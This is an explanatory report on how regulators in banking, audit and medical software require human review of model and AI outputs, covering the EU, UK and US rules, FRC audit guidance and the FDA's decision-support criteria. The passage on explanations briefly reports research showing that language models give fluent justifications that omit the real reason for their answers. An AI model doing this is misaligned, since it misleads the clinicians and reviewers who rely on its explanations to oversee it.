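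EU bank capital law requires human review when banks use their own statistical models to grade the riskiness of borrowers. Under Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, banks must validate these models regularly and use human judgement and oversight to review the grades. Reviewers must consider relevant information that the model leaves out, and the bank must document how it combines their judgement with the model's results.

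Suppose a model gives a small manufacturer a good grade based on its last three annual accounts, but a credit officer knows that the manufacturer's largest customer closed last week. The model has no field for this, but the officer should take it into account and may lower the grade. The bank must record the override and later analyse how loans with overridden grades performed.

Article 174 is meant to make a bank's capital figures reliable, and it does not require a person to review every grade. It therefore offers little protection to applicants the bank refuses, because a bank needs no capital against loans it has not made. In 2025 the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, extended its guide to the models banks use to calculate capital to cover machine learning.

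EU consumer law is more useful to a refused applicant. Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can request human intervention if a lender used automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. The consumer can obtain an explanation, give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The right applies even if the assessment was only partly automated, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an officer confirm each score. The reviewer has to be able to explain the assessment and reconsider the result, but the lender does not have to involve a person until the consumer asks.

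### A credit model whose refusals nobody reads

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 personal loan applications a year, and its model refuses 30,000 of them. A team that did not build the model validates it every January, and an analyst monitors it every month. No employee reads a refusal unless the applicant complains.

This bank appears to be doing well under the American guidance, provided that the first validation took place before the model went into use. Its yearly validation and monthly monitoring are at least as frequent as most lenders would need. Effective challenge, however, depends on what happens after January. If the validators find that the model treats seasonal workers' incomes as unstable, and the lending department refuses to correct it, the bank lacks effective challenge despite having a validation report.

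The other duties vary by jurisdiction:

| Rules | Does validation and monitoring satisfy them? | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on models | Yes, if the validators can have the model changed | Nobody has to read individual refusals |
| US consumer credit law | No | Refused applicants must receive the specific main reasons, or notice that they can ask for them |
| PRA principles | Largely, if the validation is independent | A senior manager responsible for model risk |
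| UK data protection law | No | Information for applicants, and a person who can intervene when they contest a refusal |
| EU capital rules, if the bank also uses the model for its capital figures | Only in part | People who review the model's grades, with a record of how their judgement is combined with the model |
| EU data protection and consumer credit law | No | An exception that permits solely automated refusals, and human intervention on request |
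| Singapore's guidelines, as drafted | Only in part | Human oversight suited to the risk, probably from October 2028 |

The Hong Kong circular would not apply, because a conventional credit model is not generative AI.

The bank's arrangements can catch an error that changes the refusal rate. For example, a supplier changes its data format in March, and the model begins to read some applicants' monthly incomes as annual ones. The refusal rate rises from 30% to 38%, and the analyst notices at the end of the month. By then the bank has wrongly refused hundreds of people, but it can find the affected applications and decide them again.

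In June, a credit agency confuses one applicant with a relative of the same name who went bankrupt. The model gives the applicant a low score, which is correct for the data it receives. One extra refusal among about 2,500 that month doesn't show up in the statistics, and the next validation won't reveal the error either, because the model worked correctly. A person who read the file might have noticed that the date of birth on the bankruptcy record didn't match the applicant's.

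### Should people examine the model or the individual case?

The argument from volume is strongest for very fast decisions. A bank that screens two million card payments a day for fraud would need more than 4,000 people to spend one minute on each, and customers would have to wait at the till. The argument is weaker for loans. If an employee spent 15 minutes on each of the 30,000 refusals, the work would take 7,500 hours a year, or about five full-time staff, which a bank could afford. If reviewers found and corrected an error in one refusal in 100, each correction would take 25 hours of work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weight the bank gives to the applicant's loss as well as its own.

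Reviewers can't detect some faults by reading one file at a time. Suppose the model gives self-employed borrowers a 12% risk of default when the true figure is 8%. No single file can reveal the error, because each borrower either repays or defaults, and both outcomes are consistent with either figure. Among 1,000 self-employed borrowers, however, the model predicts 120 defaults, and the bank sees about 80. If the model were right and borrowers defaulted independently, a result this low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Defaults also fall together when the economy improves, so the validators would check whether other groups defaulted less than predicted in the same year. If they did not, the model probably overstates the risk for self-employed borrowers.

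The obvious objection is that nobody catches the error in an individual case, such as the confused credit record. The person affected gains nothing from learning that the model is accurate on average. The objection is stronger because outcomes analysis can compare an estimate with what happened only if the bank made the loan. The bank never finds out whether the 30,000 people it refused would have repaid, so wrongful refusals leave much less evidence than wrongful approvals. A model could be too strict with a group for years, and if it refused almost all of them, the bank would have few repayments to show the fault.

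Supporters of model-level review can reply that applicants are well placed to find errors about themselves. An applicant who is told that the bank refused them because of a bankruptcy knows whether they were ever bankrupt. This is a good reply where the lender must give specific reasons and a person must reconsider the decision. It works less well if the reason is vague, such as "insufficient credit score", or if the applicant goes to another lender instead. A system that depends on complaints will therefore leave many errors uncorrected.

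A bank can also read a random sample of refusals. Reading 600 would take 150 hours and, if one refusal in 100 contains an error, would uncover about six errors. The bank could then estimate how common such errors are and may find their cause. This does not help the other 294 people with errors in their files, and the unread refusals would still count as solely automated under the ICO's draft guidance. The bank could help more applicants with the same amount of work by selecting files where mistakes are more likely, such as those where the credit record conflicts with the application or the score is just below the threshold.

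A bank doesn't normally see whether the applicants its model refused would have repaid. To find out, some lenders approve a small random group of applicants just below the threshold and see how many repay. Others obtain data on how the people they refused repaid other lenders. Case-level review can also help, because when an officer overrides a refusal and grants the loan, the bank eventually learns whether that applicant repaid. Officers don't choose applicants at random, so the bank can't infer from these loans how all the refused applicants would have behaved. But it can use them to test the officers' judgement in the same way as the model's. If the applicants they approve default far more often than the officers expected, the bank should change how it reviews refusals.

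## Audit: review in proportion to the risk that remains

Audit firms, like banks, can test a tool in advance or examine what it produces, and the FRC lets them combine the two. Its March 2026 guidance contains the most detailed definition of review from any regulator in audit, banking, medicine or law. Under this guidance, how much a person should review depends on the risk that remains after the firm has designed and tested the tool and trained its staff.

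The FRC wrote the guidance for the central teams that develop AI tools and the methodology (a firm's instructions for carrying out audits) that goes with them.

### Three risks to an audit

The FRC calls the most obvious risk "deficient output". A language model can fabricate information, leave it out, distort its meaning, reason badly or contradict itself. Other parts of the system can also fail, for example if scanning software misreads a figure, and a small error can grow as it passes from one component to the next. The auditor can also cause the problem, as in one FRC example where an auditor uploads the previous year's memo as background and its outdated facts lead the AI to omit important considerations.

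An auditor can misuse a correct output. The FRC describes a tool that looks for leases in a set of contracts and summarises the ones it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of everything in the contracts may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts. Checking the summary against the lease clauses wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the summary is correct.

Another risk is that the firm's methodology doesn't comply with auditing standards. An audit can then fall short even if the tool works and everybody follows instructions. The FRC thinks AI may increase this risk because its results are hard to compare with those of traditional procedures. An auditor might once have thoroughly tested 40 invoices out of 10,000, whereas an AI tool can check all 10,000 but provide less conclusive evidence about each. If the firm overestimates how strong that evidence is, its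 audit teams will do too little other work.

Reviewing a tool's outputs mainly protects against deficient output. To guard against misuse, the FRC recommends training and review by other members of the audit team. To address methodology risks, it wants the specialists who write the firm's instructions involved while the tool is in development.

### Four mitigations

A firm can reduce the risk of deficient output in four ways:

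- **Design.** The firm can split a long task into steps, make the tool cite its sources, or have a second model check the first one's work.
- **Certification.** Before releasing a tool, the firm examines how it works and tests its outputs on ordinary cases, unusual cases and known weaknesses.
- **Staff education and governance.** The firm trains auditors and sets rules on when they may use the tool and whether they may write their own prompts.
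- **Human review and oversight.** People examine the final output or, with an AI agent, also steer the work in progress.

The FRC leaves the mix of safeguards to the firm's professional judgement. Good test results and trained staff can justify lighter review, and weaknesses in other safeguards can call for more. If auditors write their own prompts, for instance, the central team can't test every prompt in advance, so its test results are a poorer guide to how the tool will perform. The firm may also need more review if it hasn't checked whether the tool's information sources are complete and accurate. When a firm releases a tool to a few teams before full certification, those teams often also carry out the full traditional procedure.

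An imperfect tool can still be certified, because the FRC accepts a higher risk of deficient output if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to find errors in the accounts. Suppose a traditional sample would detect a certain misstatement 80% of the time. Suppose also that an AI procedure would detect it 95% of the time when its output is sound, but that one output in ten is deficient and detects nothing. The AI procedure would then detect the misstatement 85.5% of the time overall (0.9 × 95%), more often than the sample, even before anyone reviews its output. The firm can make this comparison only if it has tested the tool enough to know how often its output is deficient.

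The FRC's guidance doesn't rule out dropping human review altogether, but a firm that did so would need a very good explanation. The FRC says it "may be appropriate" to do something in each of the four categories for every tool, and that language models will always carry some risk of deficient output.

### What the reviewer does

A reviewer must be competent to spot possible deficiencies in the output. Knowledge of auditing and accounting is enough for some tools, but others need a specialist. The FRC adds that knowing the company can improve the review. A trainee new to the team could check a summary against its source, but might not notice that the summary omits a factory closure that had worried the client's finance director all year.

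The reviewer evaluates five qualities of the output. Checking them takes different materials, as the board minutes illustrate:

| Is the output... | What the reviewer needs | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| appropriate for its intended use? | The purpose of the work | The summary covers strategy at length, but the team needs risks to the accounts |
| complete? | The full minutes | The summary leaves out a lawsuit |
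| accurate? | The passages it cites | The summary describes an offer to settle as a settlement |
| internally consistent? | Only the summary | Two paragraphs give different amounts for the same loan |
| consistent with the reviewer's understanding of the company? | Knowledge of the company | The summary mentions no borrowing, although the company took out a large loan in the spring |

The FRC also expects reviewers to exercise professional scepticism, be aware of automation bias and know the particular tool's main weaknesses. For example, they need to know if testing showed that the tool sounds confident even when it is wrong.

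Sometimes the reviewer should form a separate view and compare some or all of the AI's output with it. For a summary, this may mean reading the source. For an AI-generated list of ways the accounts could be materially wrong, it may mean the auditor identifies such risks personally. The FRC does not say that the auditor should do this before seeing the AI's list, although a view formed afterwards is less independent.

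How much review is enough depends on the remaining risk of deficient output, how far review can reduce that risk, and how badly an unnoticed error would affect the audit. If people can't reliably recognise a certain kind of error, longer review will do little to catch it. The FRC lists this as a reason for a firm to control more tightly when and how its auditors use the tool.

### Why the auditor still reads the board minutes

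In the FRC's example, a hypothetical firm builds a tool that summarises board minutes and points out the parts most relevant to the audit. The auditor uses it to understand the company and identify risks in the accounts.

1. The tool divides the minutes into numbered segments, so that it can cite them.
2. A language model summarises each meeting separately.
3. The model then looks at all the minutes together for themes that emerge only over the whole period, such as a customer whose late payments come up briefly at five meetings.
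4. It combines the results into a final summary, with a citation for each part.

Specialists write the prompts in advance, instructing the model to include matters of uncertain relevance but nothing that isn't in the minutes. The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and refines the prompts after finding some deficiencies. It also trains auditors to expect errors that sound fluent and confident.

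The firm's methodology still requires the auditor to read the minutes and confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The auditor must look more closely at the cited passages if part of the summary conflicts with what they already know about the company or affects their assessment of risk. The firm suggests giving the job to a team member who understands the company.

The firm had considered a more complex system, whose summaries might be so consistently good that a lighter review would be enough, possibly without reading the minutes. It decided that current models were too uncertain to achieve this, and that a simpler tool with a full reading was a more efficient way to gain enough confidence. Because a person would read the minutes, the firm could also tolerate more errors when it certified the tool.

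This reasoning depends on the models available in early 2026 and on the firm's own tests. Another firm with better models and stricter certification could reach a different conclusion under the same guidance.

### Does reading everything remove the benefit?

An auditor who reads 300 pages of meeting minutes at 30 pages an hour needs ten hours. If the auditor must still read every page when using an AI tool, the firm has paid for a tool that saves no reading, and busy staff will be tempted to sign without reading the minutes.

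The tool may still improve the audit. Suppose the minutes contain 40 relevant matters. An auditor reading alone notices 90% of them and misses four, while the tool picks out 95% and misses two. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same matter only 0.5% of the time (10% × 5%), or an average of 0.2 matters out of 40. By spending the ten hours reading, the auditor therefore finds nearly two matters that the summary left out.

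The true gain is probably smaller. Both the auditor and the tool can easily miss a vaguely worded sentence about "discussions with the bank". The auditor may also read the summary first and then skim everything it doesn't cite. In the worst case, the auditor reads only the cited passages and misses the same two matters as the tool.

The firm can recover some of the time because its methodology requires detailed review only of certain passages. A first reading at one minute a page would take five hours, and closer study of the 40 most relevant pages might take another two. But the faster the auditor reads the other 260 pages, the more likely they are to miss omissions, and checking for omissions is the main reason to read those pages.

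The objection therefore holds against the claim that such a tool will replace most of the reading. It is much weaker against the FRC's example, where the firm wants a more focused review and insights that the auditor may have missed. Other work can require less checking, as in the FRC's contract-selection example, where nobody has to check each classification.

A firm that wants to stop reading minutes would need a lot of evidence. If it tested the tool on 100 sets of minutes and found no serious omissions, the true rate of serious omissions could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 sets without a serious omission, and reading them all carefully, at ten hours each, would take 3,000 hours. A firm with 2,000 audit clients, which spends 20,000 hours a year on reading minutes, would soon save that much time. A firm with 30 clients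 spends only 300 hours a year, so it would need a decade, and by then it would have replaced the model and had to test again.

These figures also leave out the risk that auditors lose skills. George Botic, then acting chair of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, warned in late 2025 of an "automation paradox", in which people get worse at tasks they stop doing. According to Accounting Today's *A fireside chat with the PCAOB's George Botic*, he feared that auditors could lose scepticism and judgement as technology performs more of the audit. An auditor who hasn't read a set of minutes for five years may be a poor judge of what a summary should contain. The FRC mentions loss of expertise as a risk to firms, but its guidance covers only the quality of audits in which firms use AI.

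### What the auditor records

The FRC (2025) developed its earlier guidance on documenting AI with a working group of technical experts from the profession. According to XBRL International's *Auditing with AI?* (2025), the guidance distinguishes records that a firm holds centrally from notes on an individual audit file. The UK quality management standard, ISQM (UK) 1, covers the central records, and the audit documentation standard, ISA (UK) 230, covers the notes.

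The auditor records on the audit file that they used a generative AI tool to focus their review of the board minutes, how its output affected any further work, and what they concluded from the minutes. The firm keeps the rest of the tool's documentation centrally, so that hundreds of audit teams don't each describe the same tests. The FRC warns that too much documentation on the audit file can take time away from more useful audit work.

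An auditor could write all of these notes without having read the 300 pages. A more convincing note would list the matters that the auditor found in the minutes but the tool left out, or state that there were none and name the person who read the minutes. These lists would also help the central team monitor the tool for patterns of failure, as the FRC suggests firms do, because one omitted lawsuit is more significant if three other teams have reported the same problem.

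### The American standards

The PCAOB has not published anything comparable. The nearest text is its *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), for which staff spoke to several companies and audit firms, mainly larger ones. Some of the firms expected supervisors to apply "the same level of diligence" to work done with generative AI as to other work. The staff were reporting the firms' own policy, and the update is neither a rule nor a statement of the Board's views.

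"The same diligence" may also be the wrong amount of review. A manager who reviews a trainee's summary of the minutes can ask what the trainee left out and why, and knows from experience what trainees tend to get wrong. A language model makes different mistakes, and its answer to the same question may be fabricated. The FRC's approach seems better here because it ties the amount of review to how well the particular tool performs.

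The PCAOB's binding standards apply whether or not the auditor used AI. AS 1201, the standard on supervision, requires the engagement partner and other supervisors to review the team's work and evaluate whether the team performed and documented it, whether it met its objectives and whether the results support the conclusions. The extent of supervision depends on the company, the task, the risk of misstatement and the skill of the team member. The standard does not list software reliability among these factors, although a supervisor could consider it as part of the nature of the task.

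AS 1215, the standard on audit documentation, requires a file from which an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when. For the minutes, the file would name the person who used the tool and the manager who reviewed the result. The standard dates from 2004 and doesn't specify whether the team must keep its prompts.

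Newer amendments to the standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk apply to fiscal years that began on or after 15 December 2025. They set out what auditors must do when they use technology to analyse large amounts of electronic data. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, notes that the PCAOB did not mention AI when it adopted the amendments, but that they cover AI-assisted work. One amended paragraph requires the auditor to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outside sources and passed on, such as a file of bank transactions. Even a perfect AI analysis of altered bank records would give the wrong answer. PCAOB staff have published examples of how to apply the paragraph.

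Many people have asked the PCAOB for more guidance on AI. Its own technology working group urged it in May 2024 to issue guidance and test AI in the field, but the board did not release the group's report until September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025). In July 2026 the board published a draft strategic plan. Soyoung Ho's article *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026–2030, seeks public feedback* quotes Richard Chambers, a former head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, on the questions that firms need answered. His first was "How much human oversight is enough?", followed by how to test an AI-generated result and what to document.

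By late November 2026 the PCAOB still had no answer. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists a research project on technology and planned staff guidance on "super intelligence", apparently the board's new term for AI. QC 1000, the board's new standard on how firms manage the quality of their work, takes effect on 15 December 2026. In early December the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, published a statement by its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the statement's subtitle as "The Guiding Principles Still Hold", which suggests continuity rather than a new test for human review.

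In the meantime, a firm can ask the PCAOB's staff. Since June 2026 they have offered informal views on how to apply the standards, according to the newsletter of the AAA Auditing Section (2026), a group of auditing academics. The staff don't plan to publish the requests, but they may issue guidance on common questions. One firm might therefore learn that its review of AI summaries is too light while its competitors keep reviewing them the same way.

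American auditors of private companies follow standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the national body for accountants. In October 2026, it issued a practice aid on AI that offers advice but sets no new standards. According to Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, the engagement partner should understand the AI tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them correctly. These duties concern the tool more than any single output, but the AICPA adds that auditors remain responsible for supervision and review. Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the board is considering further guidance on generative and agentic AI.

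### The international standards

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries adopt, including the UK with some additions. Under its ISA 220 (Revised), the engagement partner is responsible for directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work. The partner must personally review the documentation of significant matters and significant judgements, but does not have to read everything. Another team member could check the summary of the board minutes, while the partner reviews the conclusion that a lawsuit threatens the company's survival. The standard's explanatory material already warns of automation bias.

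The international ethics code for accountants, which a separate board maintains, also covers AI. An accountant who plans to use the output of technology must determine whether it is appropriate for the intended purpose. This requirement resembles one of the FRC's five checks, and it applies to accountants in companies as well as to auditors.

The IAASB has held roundtables on whether AI requires changes to its standards. Participants broadly agreed that ISA 220 (Revised) and the international standard on quality management are a strong foundation for managing the risks of technology, according to the *Public Policy and Technical Alert February 2026* (2026) from the CAQ, an American body that represents audit firms. The IAASB will use the participants' comments in its future work on technology and quality management. It has not described the reviewer's task in nearly as much detail as the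 FRC has.

### What can an inspector enforce?

The FRC's guidance refers to "professional judgement" throughout. The term could seem to allow almost any amount of review, because a firm could describe reading every page or reading none as a judgement.

Under ISA 200, the auditing standard that sets out an auditor's overall objectives, professional judgement can't justify a decision that the facts or the audit evidence do not support. An inspector can therefore ask for the reasons behind a light review and test them. If the firm relied on its certification, the inspector can ask whether the tests looked for omissions as well as fabricated statements, whether they included any banks if the client is a bank, and whether the supplier has updated the model since.

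The firm's own methodology gives the inspector a firmer basis for criticism. If it requires auditors to read the minutes, a team that hasn't read them has departed from its instructions, which leaves little room to argue about judgement. This could discourage firms from writing demanding instructions, because a vague requirement to "review the output as appropriate" is harder to break. An inspector who found such wording would have to criticise the firm's system of quality management instead of the individual team.

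Disagreements about degree are harder to settle. Suppose one firm certifies its tool if the tool omits a relevant matter in no more than 2% of tests, another accepts 5%, and both let auditors read only the cited passages. The FRC sets no maximum, so an inspector would have to show that 5% was unreasonable for that use, given everything else the team did. Chambers fears that without clearer expectations, every firm will develop its own approach and the inconsistency could harm audit quality. A fixed maximum would make firms easier to compare, but the acceptable omission rate depends on whether other procedures cover the same risk, and a limit set for 2026 models would soon be out of date.

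American firms, by contrast, have no guidance on AI and may learn what the PCAOB considers sufficient only when its inspectors criticise a finished audit. Fieldguide notes that a board member has already publicly raised this concern about "regulating by inspection". British firms can at least learn from the FRC's guidance which questions to expect.

Accountants in the UK have generally welcomed the guidance, with reservations. Daniel Clark chairs the technology board of ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), he is disappointed that automation bias appears in "just a single paragraph". The FRC mentions it in several places, including its description of review and the board-minutes example. But Clark's underlying complaint is fair, because the FRC tells firms to train staff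 in strategies for avoiding automation bias without describing any.

Clark also wanted advice on dealing with software suppliers, because most AI tools in audit are features added to existing products. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, said that smaller firms depend heavily on outside providers and don't have the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the FRC often refers to. A small firm may therefore have no test results of its own to justify less review. The FRC accepts that assurance from a third party can provide valuable information, but a supplier's average accuracy across all its customers may not hold for a small firm's clients. Until such a firm has better evidence, its safest course is to have somebody read the minutes.

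## Medical devices: whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, the makers of some medical software can choose whether to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations, and that choice helps determine whether the FDA examines the software. If clinicians can review the basis, the software may not count as a medical device, in which case its maker can sell it without giving the FDA any evidence that it works. If they can't, it is a device, and the maker often needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Audit firms have a similar choice between relying more on testing a tool and relying more on reviewing its output.

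Congress created this rule in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA published its final interpretation in 2022 and replaced it in January 2026.

### The four criteria

Under this section, software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria, as the FDA numbers them:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
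2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables them to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when they decide about an individual patient.

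The first two criteria concern the software's input data. A radiologist's written report and a single blood glucose result are medical information. A scan is an image, and the readings from a glucose monitor worn all day form a pattern. The FDA accepts that information and patterns lie on a continuum. Software that analyses scans is a device however well it explains its recommendations, so the fourth criterion does not affect the status of most AI in radiology.

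The third criterion covers software for nurses and pharmacists as well as doctors. Software that advises patients fails it, and so does software that directs a professional to one specific action. After notice and a period for comment, the health secretary can still classify software that meets all four criteria as a device if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

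### What the software should disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated it, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies;
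- relevant information about the particular patient with each output, including any data that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Only the last item changes from patient to patient. The FDA adds that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example which entries in the record met which criteria in a guideline. It wants them to have adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary.

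The FDA gives two nearly identical examples, a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs and one that ranks treatments for depression. Both use the patient's diagnosis and demographics and the outcomes in a database of clinical studies. The chemotherapy tool passes because it provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and shows the warnings from each drug's label. An oncologist who doubts the top-ranked drug can open the study and find, for example, that it enrolled nobody over 70. The depression tool fails because it gives the psychiatrist only the ranking.

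In another example, software suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its labelling summarises its performance. It still fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the developers kept their training and validation data separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Good test results don't make up for this missing information, although in banking they can justify leaving individual outputs unread. The maker could still use the results to seek authorisation for the software as a device.

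### Automation bias and urgent decisions

When the FDA judges whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation, it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. Software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis. Examples include sepsis alarms and software that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre.

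Better disclosure doesn't solve the problem when clinicians lack the time to review it. If a ward doctor received 30 warnings in a shift and needed ten minutes to examine the basis of each, the reviews would take five hours, so the doctor would have to act on most of the warnings without reviewing them. The FDA responds by treating such software as a device and examining it before doctors depend on it.

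Software used in urgent settings can still qualify. The FDA's examples include standard order sets for critical care admissions and alerts about dangerous drug interactions. The FDA has not set a minimum review time in minutes, so makers have to infer the limit from examples.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, compare it with the 2022 version criterion by criterion. The main differences are:

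| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3, so the software is a regulated device | Still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA deleted this statement and lists several risk scores among the software it would not regulate |
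| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under criterion 3 | Discussed under criterion 4 |
| Explanation of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user |
| Amount of information | No warning about excess | Makers should avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first |

In their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency also removed time-critical decisions from its interpretation of criterion 3 but still considers them under criterion 4. The change makes little practical difference because software has to meet both criteria.

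Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device, but the FDA has stated that it does not intend to act against such software for breaking the rules. This is called enforcement discretion, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the agency can withdraw it if it thinks that necessary.

The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of examples. In each pair, a small change brings the software back under regulation, and Faruq and Deoras identify the criterion that it then fails:

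| Software the FDA would not regulate | Change that brings it back | Criterion it then fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| The same software | It also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | 1 and 2 |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
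| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | It does this for acute pain after an injury | 4 |
| Drafts a radiology report, including a diagnosis, from the radiologist's findings | It analyses the image itself | 1 |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | It predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | 4 |

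The two versions of the cardiovascular software could use the same inputs and give equally clear explanations. A doctor who sees a high long-term risk can check the blood test and read the supporting study before the patient's next appointment, but a doctor who sees a warning about the next 24 hours needs to act that day. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA doesn't say which prediction periods between these extremes would qualify.

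The prediction period is also an imperfect measure of the time available for review. A doctor who receives one short-term warning on a quiet afternoon could examine it thoroughly, while a doctor in a busy clinic might spend ten seconds on a long-term score. A maker can't know how busy each clinic will be, but the FDA can at least assess the prediction period before anyone uses the software.

The policy on single recommendations is harder to defend. In 2022 the FDA reasoned that people are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when the software gives only one than when it gives a list. That concern still applies when only one option is appropriate, and the software often determines whether that is the case. Suppose it wrongly rates a rare infection as highly improbable and presents pneumonia as the only diagnosis. The doctor then has to think of the infection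 without the reminder a list might have given.

Makers can reasonably respond that padding a correct answer with poor alternatives would waste the clinician's time and might lead to worse choices. The law firm King & Spalding also argued, in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022), that the FDA's earlier policy had added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the statute.

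Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger see a broader reading of the exemption and worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated. The change is substantial for a company that sells risk scores, because the FDA considered its product a regulated device in 2022 and the company may now be able to sell it without FDA review.

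### Nobody has to open the explanation

The fourth criterion depends on the maker's intent and the information the maker provides, so the chemotherapy tool would keep its legal status even if every doctor prescribed the first drug on the list without opening a study.

The FDA's general rules treat a product's labelling and advertising as evidence of its intended use, so a company that told hospitals their doctors no longer needed to read the studies would undermine its claim to the exemption. Merely knowing that some doctors don't read them would generally not undermine that claim.

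The FDA comes closest to considering real behaviour when it says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. A developer could give 20 oncologists a recommendation based on an unsuitable study and see how many can find the problem. This would show whether oncologists can review the basis of a recommendation when asked, but not whether they do so in ordinary work when patients are waiting.

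Under data protection law in the UK and California, by contrast, the test is what the reviewer does. A lender's decision can become solely automated if the loan officer ignores the file. Software doesn't become a device because a doctor ignores its explanation, although the doctor may be negligent, which is a matter for malpractice law and licensing boards.

### Does a summary reveal the basis of one recommendation?

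A neural network may combine hundreds of details from a patient's record using millions of numerical weights that no person chose. Its labelling can include a plain-language summary of how developers trained it on 100,000 records and how well it performed at ten hospitals. But if it recommends surgery for one patient and physiotherapy for another, both of their doctors read the same summary. Critics can therefore object that the summary describes the software but not the basis of either recommendation.

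Adding an explanation for each patient may not help. Software can list the details that seem to have influenced a prediction most, but such methods only approximate what the network did. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that these explanations are unreliable for individual decisions and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Language models can write a fluent justification for any answer, but it may not be the real reason. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

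Defenders of the FDA's approach can reply that the "basis" of a recommendation is the evidence for it. Doctors don't know what happens in a colleague's brain, but they can ask which findings and studies support the colleague's advice. Similarly, a doctor can check whether software used the right blood test and whether the guideline it cites applies to the patient. The FDA also asks for more than a general summary. The mammogram software failed partly because it didn't show which variables most influenced its recommendation.

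The reply is convincing when the recommendation has a source outside the software. If a language model cites a treatment guideline, the doctor can read the guideline and decide whether the advice follows from it, regardless of how the model arrived at it. The reply is much less convincing for a risk score from a network trained on data. A doctor who sees an 18% risk of a heart attack can correct a wrong blood pressure reading, but can't tell from the inputs whether the risk should have been 9%. No published guideline contains the calculation, so the doctor has to trust the score or ignore it.

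The 2026 guidance makes this weakness worse, because it accepts a summary of the "general approach" and mentions the logic only as something the summary could include. More detail wouldn't necessarily help a busy clinician, and a full list of weights wouldn't help anyone. When a clinician can't check a score against anything else, testing by someone independent of the maker protects patients better than a longer description. The device rules can require such testing, but the FDA now uses its enforcement discretion to exempt some scores from those rules.

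### How regulators test the clinician and the software together

If software is a device, the FDA can examine how it performs before it is used on patients. When software helps a clinician interpret images, its accuracy alone doesn't show how accurate the clinician will be when using it, because the clinician may ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. Makers therefore often run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same images with and without the software. Researchers compare both sets of answers with a reference diagnosis, usually from a panel of experts. If the same clinician reads an image twice, the researchers usually leave several weeks between the readings so that the clinician forgets the first.

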